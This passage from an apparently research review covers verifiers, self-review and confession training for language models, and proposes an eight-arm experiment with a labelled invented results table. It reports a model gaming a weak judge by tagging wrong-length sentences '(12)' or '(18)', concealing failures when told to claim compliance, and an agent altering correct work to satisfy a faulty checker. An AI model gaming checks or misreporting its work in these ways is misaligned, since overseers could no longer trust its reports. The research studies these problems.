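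A model can often find an error in a solution by comparing it with a correct one, and Wu and Raghunathan's remedy relies on this. They gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and trained a second copy to produce similar feedback without seeing the reference. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts.

The loop solved 27.4% of the hard problems with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. On the hardest science questions, the loop's score rose from 2.1% to 21.0%. Some of that gain may come from subject knowledge that the verifier learned from the reference solutions and passed on in its feedback.

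Wu and Raghunathan tested whether the feedback itself had improved by using the answer key for all verdicts and varying only the explanations. On hard problems, the untrained model's explanations added 5.2 points over a bare message that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and the trained verifier's added another 3.2. The feedback loop also beat the same number of fresh attempts with the original Qwen3-8B, but not with a version trained by reinforcement learning only to get its first answer right, perhaps because that version had never learned to use feedback.

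Wu and Raghunathan then trained this version inside the loop. It read the verifier's feedback, but its reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the key, not on the verifier's verdicts. Its first answers also improved without a verifier, from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems. The same amount of extra ordinary training did not improve them. Most of the improvement also appeared when the model used its own untrained feedback, so practice at revising may matter more for first answers than the quality of the verifier.

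### Confessions

Training can also reward a model for reporting its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers as usual and then writes a separate report. The report lists the instructions that applied, whether the answer followed each one, and anything the model was unsure about. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and that reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it broke an instruction.

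OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge of the main answer was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge missed more of these violations as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly all of its violations.

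Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty earns more reward in a confession because it is easier than lying. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, cheating earns more reward on average for the answer. In the confession, the model can point to how it cheated. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average than a lie that works half the time.

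This training clearly affects whether a model admits violations. Barak and colleagues found that after training, the model was more likely than before to name the instruction it had broken, although results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. There is no comparable evidence that the model commits fewer violations. The confession's reward does not directly discourage them, and both OpenAI and Barak and colleagues describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour, not prevent it. The training could still affect violations indirectly, because it changes the same weights that produce the main answer, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out.

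Confessions also depend on the model noticing what it did. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. A model that believes the rink dates from 1896 would not report that date as an error.

A small independent replication trained Qwen3-8B on a similar sentence-length task, with a program checking the confessions. Confessions became more honest over 100 steps, but the share of answers in which every sentence was the right length rose only from 5% to 10% in a sample of 64, which could easily be chance. Confessions stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against the model. When told to claim full compliance whatever the truth, the model admitted only about 3% of its failures.

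## Designing one test of all the conditions

The experiments on checking used such different tasks, models and controls that their results can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | Task | Verifier | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Grade-school maths, GPT-4 | The model itself | Answer key decides when to review | 95.5% → 91.5% after one review; 97.5% with the key |
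| Stechly and colleagues | Graph colouring | The model itself or a program | 15 blind retries | 2% with self-critique, 34–38% with the program, 40% with blind retries |
| Li and colleagues | TruthfulQA (BLEURT) | The model itself | Earlier answers without critiques | 72.8 with critiques, 60.7 without, 66.8 for a single answer |
| Jiang and colleagues | Exact word counts, GPT-5.6 Sol | Program | None for extra attempts | 5.2% → 99.6% |
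| Verma | Python problems, 1.5B model | Tests | Blind retry and placebo | 68.8% with test feedback, 68.8% with placebo, 74.9% with blind retry |
| İşcan | 290 hard coding cases | Tests | Blind retry and placebo | 26 solved with code and test facts, 11 with placebo, 26 with blind retry |
| Guey and Bougault | Accepting good edits | Program | A different model as fresh reader | Authors rejected 15.3%, fresh readers 20.4% |
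| Kruthof | Research briefs | Model judge (scoring only) | "Continue" instead of pressure | Adherence 0.325 points lower under pressure |
| Awuni and colleagues | Multiple choice, user insists on a wrong option | The model itself | No request to verify | Wrong option chosen in 67.0% of cases, 74.7% without the request |

Stechly and colleagues did not include a placebo or pressure condition, and Verma and İşcan tested only small models writing short programs. The design proposed here would combine all these conditions in one experiment, which nobody has done.

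### What a fair comparison needs

Kamoi and colleagues include a checklist for self-correction experiments in their survey. They note that papers often mix up three claims: that a model can improve its best answer unaided, that it can do so with outside help, and that the whole procedure beats other methods. To support either of the first two claims, an experiment must start from the best first answer the system can produce. To support the third, it must compare the procedure with a method that uses about as much compute, such as a majority vote.

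The checklist rules out oracle labels and recommends measuring how accurate the feedback is, as well as how good the final answers are.

A test of a source-based verifier needs an extra run in which the generator has the source from the start. RARR, an early method, searches for evidence to correct a finished draft but doesn't search before writing it. Kamoi and colleagues consider this an unfair test of whether review improves the best possible draft, because the same search could have improved the draft itself.

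### Eight arms that share a draft

The generator would write one draft for each item, from a prompt that states every requirement the reviewers will check. The experimenters would then save the conversation and continue it separately in each arm, so that no arm starts with a better draft. The generator would write one more answer in every arm except the single-answer arm, even if the draft was right.

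| Arm | What the generator receives | What the difference from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Nothing; the draft counts | – |
| Blind retry | The original prompt | A second attempt |
| Placebo | The draft and a report with no information about errors | Seeing the draft and a request to revise it |
| Weak self-review | The draft and a general request to check it | The model's own unguided check |
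| Strong self-review | An itemised report by the same model from a fresh conversation | A structured check and a fresh start |
| Model judge | The same kind of report by a different model | The other model's knowledge and judgement |
| Exact or source-based verifier | The same kind of report by a program, or by a judge with a source | Better evidence for the verdicts |
| Deliberately wrong verifier | The same reports, with a known share made false | The cost of following bad reports |

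A single blind retry should not improve accuracy on average, because a fresh answer is as likely to be right as the first. It will fix some wrong answers and break about as many right ones. Retrying helps only when there is a way to tell which answer to keep. The experimenters should therefore count fixes and breaks separately, since a user with an exact verifier can keep every draft that passes and avoid the breaks.

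One revision is enough for the main comparison. For exact word counts, a run with up to four revisions would also be useful, because even strong models usually need more than one.

The reports should be equally detailed in every arm. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026), Self-Refine's success at a game of twenty questions fell from 73% to 19% when the feedback was reduced to a bare verdict. If a program listed every error and a judge only wrote "incorrect", the extra detail alone could explain the program's advantage. The placebo should use the same layout but only restate the requirements. It shouldn't reveal whether the draft is right or be presented as a diagnosis.

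Unlike weak self-review, strong self-review uses an itemised check and takes place in a fresh conversation. Running the itemised check in the original conversation on part of the test set would separate the effects of these two differences.

### When the reviewer could have answered alone

The model-judge arm needs another control, in which the reviewer gets the question without the draft, because a strong reviewer may simply solve the problem again. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) ran this control in *Revision or Re-Solving?*. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini's drafts were right 33.3% of the time, Gemini Flash's revisions of them were right 87.4% of the time, and Gemini Flash's answers without the drafts were right 89.9% of the time. The 54-point gain from revision is therefore no evidence that the draft was useful.

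Ning and colleagues also gave the reviewer an empty draft with the right format. On coding problems, this raised scores by 25.9 and 42.9 points over answering alone in the two pairs of models they tested. They suggest that an empty program helps the reviewer write complete code that handles input and output correctly. If so, a better first prompt might have produced much of the same gain, which is why the checklist includes one.

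Results can also reverse when two models swap roles. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5, while GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. The proposed test should therefore run each pair in both directions and include the judge's own answers.

### Reports that are wrong on purpose

The deliberately wrong verifier would show how much accuracy the generator loses by relying on a bad report. One version could copy the error rates that Gupta and Joshi list for a model judge on competition maths. Another could reverse half of all pass/fail verdicts at random. Those verdicts would carry no information, so any gain would have to come from something else.

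*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results that an agent received. It also tested a filter that requested each result twice and kept it only if the two versions were similar. The filter never accepted a corrupted result, yet it lowered Llama's HotpotQA score by 1.7 to 4.8 points, probably because it also discarded many good results. At 30% corruption, about 70% of results should have been good, but the filter kept only about half. The wrong-verifier arm should therefore vary false acceptances and false rejections separately.

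### Adding pressure

Every arm would run both with pressure and with neutral text of the same length in its place, a control that Dutta and colleagues used. Fixed scripts are best for applying the pressure, because a simulated user that adapts to each reply would put different pressure on each arm. *SPINE* (2026) instead uses a language model to generate the pressure over as many as 25 turns, which may be more realistic. The insistent user should be right in some of the scripts, so that a model can't score well just by refusing to change its answer.

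*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a baseline, a neutral challenge, false pressure and self-refinement on a task of judging whether statements were truthful or deceptive. False pressure lowered accuracy by 6.3 points on average, and self-refinement recovered part of the loss. OpenAI's o3 fell from 73% to 55% on deceptive statements, while accuracy on truthful ones stayed stable or rose slightly, so the average understated the loss on deceptive statements. Because the study had only one self-refinement condition, it can't show whether pressure makes refinement more or less useful. Testing that would require measuring the gain from each kind of review with and without pressure, then comparing the two gains.

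Strong self-review has an advantage here because it runs in a fresh conversation without the pressure. A blind retry from a prompt without the pressure would show how much of its gain comes from removing the pressure alone.

### The task battery

The battery needs six kinds of item, because a method that helps with one can harm another.

To measure what a source adds, the test needs questions about events after the model's training data ended, which the model can't answer from memory. Self-review will almost never help on those questions, so the test also needs questions about older facts that the generator gets right only some of the time.

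Questions with false premises, such as "Why did John Gamgee build the first artificial ice rink in Paris?", test whether a reviewer challenges the premise. Each needs a matching question with a true premise, because a model that rejects every premise would otherwise score well. Graders should also look for replies that rely on a false belief without explicitly endorsing it. SPINE's main measure counts a model as giving in only if it endorses the false belief as a general truth. One reply passed even though its advice discriminated against Vietnamese people based on a stereotype the user had introduced.

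The test should include constraints that a program can check, because feedback on these can be nearly perfect. It should also include constraints that need judgement, such as a respectful tone, to find out whether the results carry over to requirements without an exact verifier. People should score compliance with the second kind, because Kruthof's judge missed many violations.

Tasks whose goal conflicts with a rule show whether review makes a model more honest or only better at appearing to finish. If an agent can't open the document it has to forward, accurately reporting the problem should count as a success.

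A test needs correct drafts to measure how much damage a review does. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 143 correct programs and 157 buggy ones. It accepted none of the buggy programs, so it would have had a perfect score on a test with only wrong drafts, but it rejected 26 of the correct ones. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews and rejected the program in all of them. In 168 of those reviews, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

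### Avoiding ceilings and leaked answers

If nearly all the first drafts are correct, review can't improve them much. Guey and Bougault therefore chose mid-tier models, since the strongest ones pass nearly all of IFEval. That choice doesn't show how the strongest models behave, so harder tasks are a better solution. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) puts several constraints in one prompt. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word over eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A reply passes only if it meets all of them.

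Some combinations of constraints may be impossible to satisfy, so each prompt should come with a human answer that satisfies it. Jiang and colleagues had such answers for their lexical and compositional tasks. The experimenters could add constraints until about 60% of a generator's first drafts pass. They should do this on separate pilot items, because keeping only items that the generator had just failed would make any second attempt appear to help.

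Old public questions are risky because their answers may be in the training data. Ning and colleagues used 1,054 coding problems released after their models' training cutoffs. The proposed battery could likewise use factual questions released after the cutoffs, and its constraint tasks could use new combinations of words and limits. The experimenters should keep the items private until the runs are finished.

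### Separate graders

The source of the feedback shouldn't also give the final score, because a revision can satisfy a checker without becoming a better answer. İşcan guarded against this with hidden tests. In Verma's experiment, the feedback included inputs from the same tests that decided the score. That overlap could only have helped the test-feedback arm, which makes the arm's failure to beat blind retry more convincing.

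For factual items, the feedback could come from one source and the score from an answer key that people wrote using a different source. For word limits, a second program could count the words, and people could check that the text still answers the question. The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which arm produced them.

Software bugs can also favour one arm. Verma found and fixed four before they affected the results, including code extraction that removed indentation, a token limit that affected only one arm, and a setting that made every retry identical, which would have made blind retry useless.

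One arm should run twice to show how much results vary when nothing changes. In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) ran the same set-up twice for an agent that designs machine-learning systems, and test accuracy differed by up to 4.8 points.

### Checking the verifier

A verifier that rejects correct work can cause the errors it is meant to prevent. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied programs written by language models to judge whether an agent has completed a task in services such as Slack and Box. In one case, the agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the result. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the new result.

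To find out why such programs reject correct work, the researchers examined 149 false rejections by 22 of them:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong identifier or data format | 109 |
| Other errors in linking the check to the task | 16 |
| Required something to stay unchanged that the user hadn't asked to preserve | 9 |
| Left out a permitted alternative | 8 |
| Demanded an exact match | 7 |

Nearly three quarters of the wrong rejections came from identifiers or formats, which anyone checking a sample of rejections could probably spot. After the researchers edited the rules, the programs accepted all 149 results. A program that accepts everything would do the same, so they also tried 18 results that should fail. The edited programs rejected all 18, compared with 17 before the edits. This is only limited reassurance because four of the programs had no such test, and a verifier that wrongly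 accepts 15% of bad results would still reject 18 in a row about 5% of the time.

AgentProofBench also supports including the placebo arm. Agents starting from partly completed tasks produced correct final results in 42 of 44 cases when they received a neutral message to keep checking and preserve valid work, compared with 33 of 44 when a program decided whether to accept the result. This gap arose partly because the programs sometimes withheld correct work.

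False acceptance is the more common problem with model judges. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and used their own verdicts as feedback for five turns. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and the verifier accepted 87.7% of the initially wrong answers at some point in the loop.

In the proposed experiment, people would label at least 200 right and 200 wrong answers for each verifier before the main run. The experimenters would fix any faults in the verifier, measure both its error rates on new answers, and then leave it unchanged. A source-based verifier must also be able to report that it found no answer. It could use the rule in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), under which a Wikipedia passage supports an answer only if it supports the whole answer, and the result is otherwise "insufficient".

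### How many items the test needs

Suppose one arm fixes 8% of the items that another gets wrong and breaks 3% that it gets right, both as shares of all items. Score each item +1 if fixed, −1 if broken and 0 otherwise. The average is the gain, $\delta = 0.08 - 0.03 = 0.05$, and the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = 0.08 + 0.03 - 0.05^2 = 0.1075.$$

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% level:

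$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 338.$$

A slightly stricter version, which Connor published in 1987, uses the larger variance of 0.11 for the significance threshold:

$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.11} + 0.84\sqrt{0.1075}\right)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 343.$$

The two arms would differ on only about 38 of these 343 items, with 27 favouring one arm and 10 or 11 favouring the other. The exact form of McNemar's test needs somewhat more items. If the arms differed on more items, with 14.5% changing from wrong to right and 9.5% from right to wrong, detecting the same 5-point gain would take about 750 items.

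Small tests can miss useful gains. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that with 60 tasks, a gain below 10 percentage points cannot reach significance, because an arm must win at least six tasks even if it loses none.

The proposed design also makes seven comparisons between adjacent arms. Dividing the 5% significance level by seven to allow for this raises the requirement from 343 to about 546 items. Detecting whether pressure changes a review's benefit by 5 points would take about 675 items, even at the ordinary 5% level, if results with and without pressure varied independently. Truthfulness and constraint adherence each need a full set of items, because a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, sensibly reports results for smaller groups with intervals but doesn't test them for significance.

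These figures assume that the items are unrelated. Four prompts that differ only in the city or the word limit are variants of one task, and a model that fails one will often fail the others. Under the formula for correlated voters, four variants with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.6 unrelated items, so the test would need 1,365 variants instead of 546 separate tasks. Kotawala found that treating MMLU-Pro questions on the same subject as related raised the number of unresolved comparisons between neighbouring models from four of nine to six.

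Collecting more answers to each question can also help, because averaging them reduces some of the randomness. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), using ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But extra answers don't make up for a narrow set of questions.

### Reading an invented set of results

Suppose the experiment used 1,000 unrelated tasks with constraints that a program can check. The results below are invented. The fixes and breaks come from the runs without pressure.

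| Arm | Fixed | Broken | Right, no pressure | Right, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | – | – | 60% | 50% |
| Blind retry | 120 | 120 | 60% | 50% |
| Placebo | 70 | 60 | 61% | 51% |
| Weak self-review | 90 | 80 | 61% | 51% |
| Strong self-review | 120 | 60 | 66% | 62% |
| Model judge | 150 | 50 | 70% | 67% |
| Exact verifier | 200 | 10 | 79% | 75% |
| Verifier with one false report in five | 160 | 70 | 69% | 64% |
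| *Extra run: judge answers alone* | – | – | 72% | – |
| *Extra run: blind retry without the pressure* | – | – | – | 60% |

Without the controls, every kind of review seems to help. The exact verifier adds 19 points, the model judge 10 and strong self-review 6. Strong self-review looks twice as useful under pressure, where it adds 12 points. Even the faulty verifier adds 9 points.

The controls change most of these conclusions. A user with an exact verifier would keep the 600 drafts that passed. Revising the rest with the verifier's reports would bring the number of passing drafts to 800, while blind retries would bring it to 720. So 12 points of the 20-point gain come from knowing which drafts failed and trying again, and 8 come from the contents of the reports. If the placebo, which would reach 670, were the only comparison, the reports would seem to add 13 points.

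The judge's reports raise accuracy to 70%, but the judge gets 72% by answering alone, so the user would do better to ask it directly. Weak self-review does no better than the placebo. Without pressure, strong self-review beats the placebo by 5 points, so the structured check or the fresh conversation seems to help. Under pressure, its lead is 12 points, but 10 of those come from making a new attempt without the pressure.

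The faulty verifier helps here only because so many drafts were wrong. It fixes 40% of wrong drafts and breaks about 11.7% of right ones. By the net-gain formula, it would lower accuracy if more than about 77% of the drafts were right.
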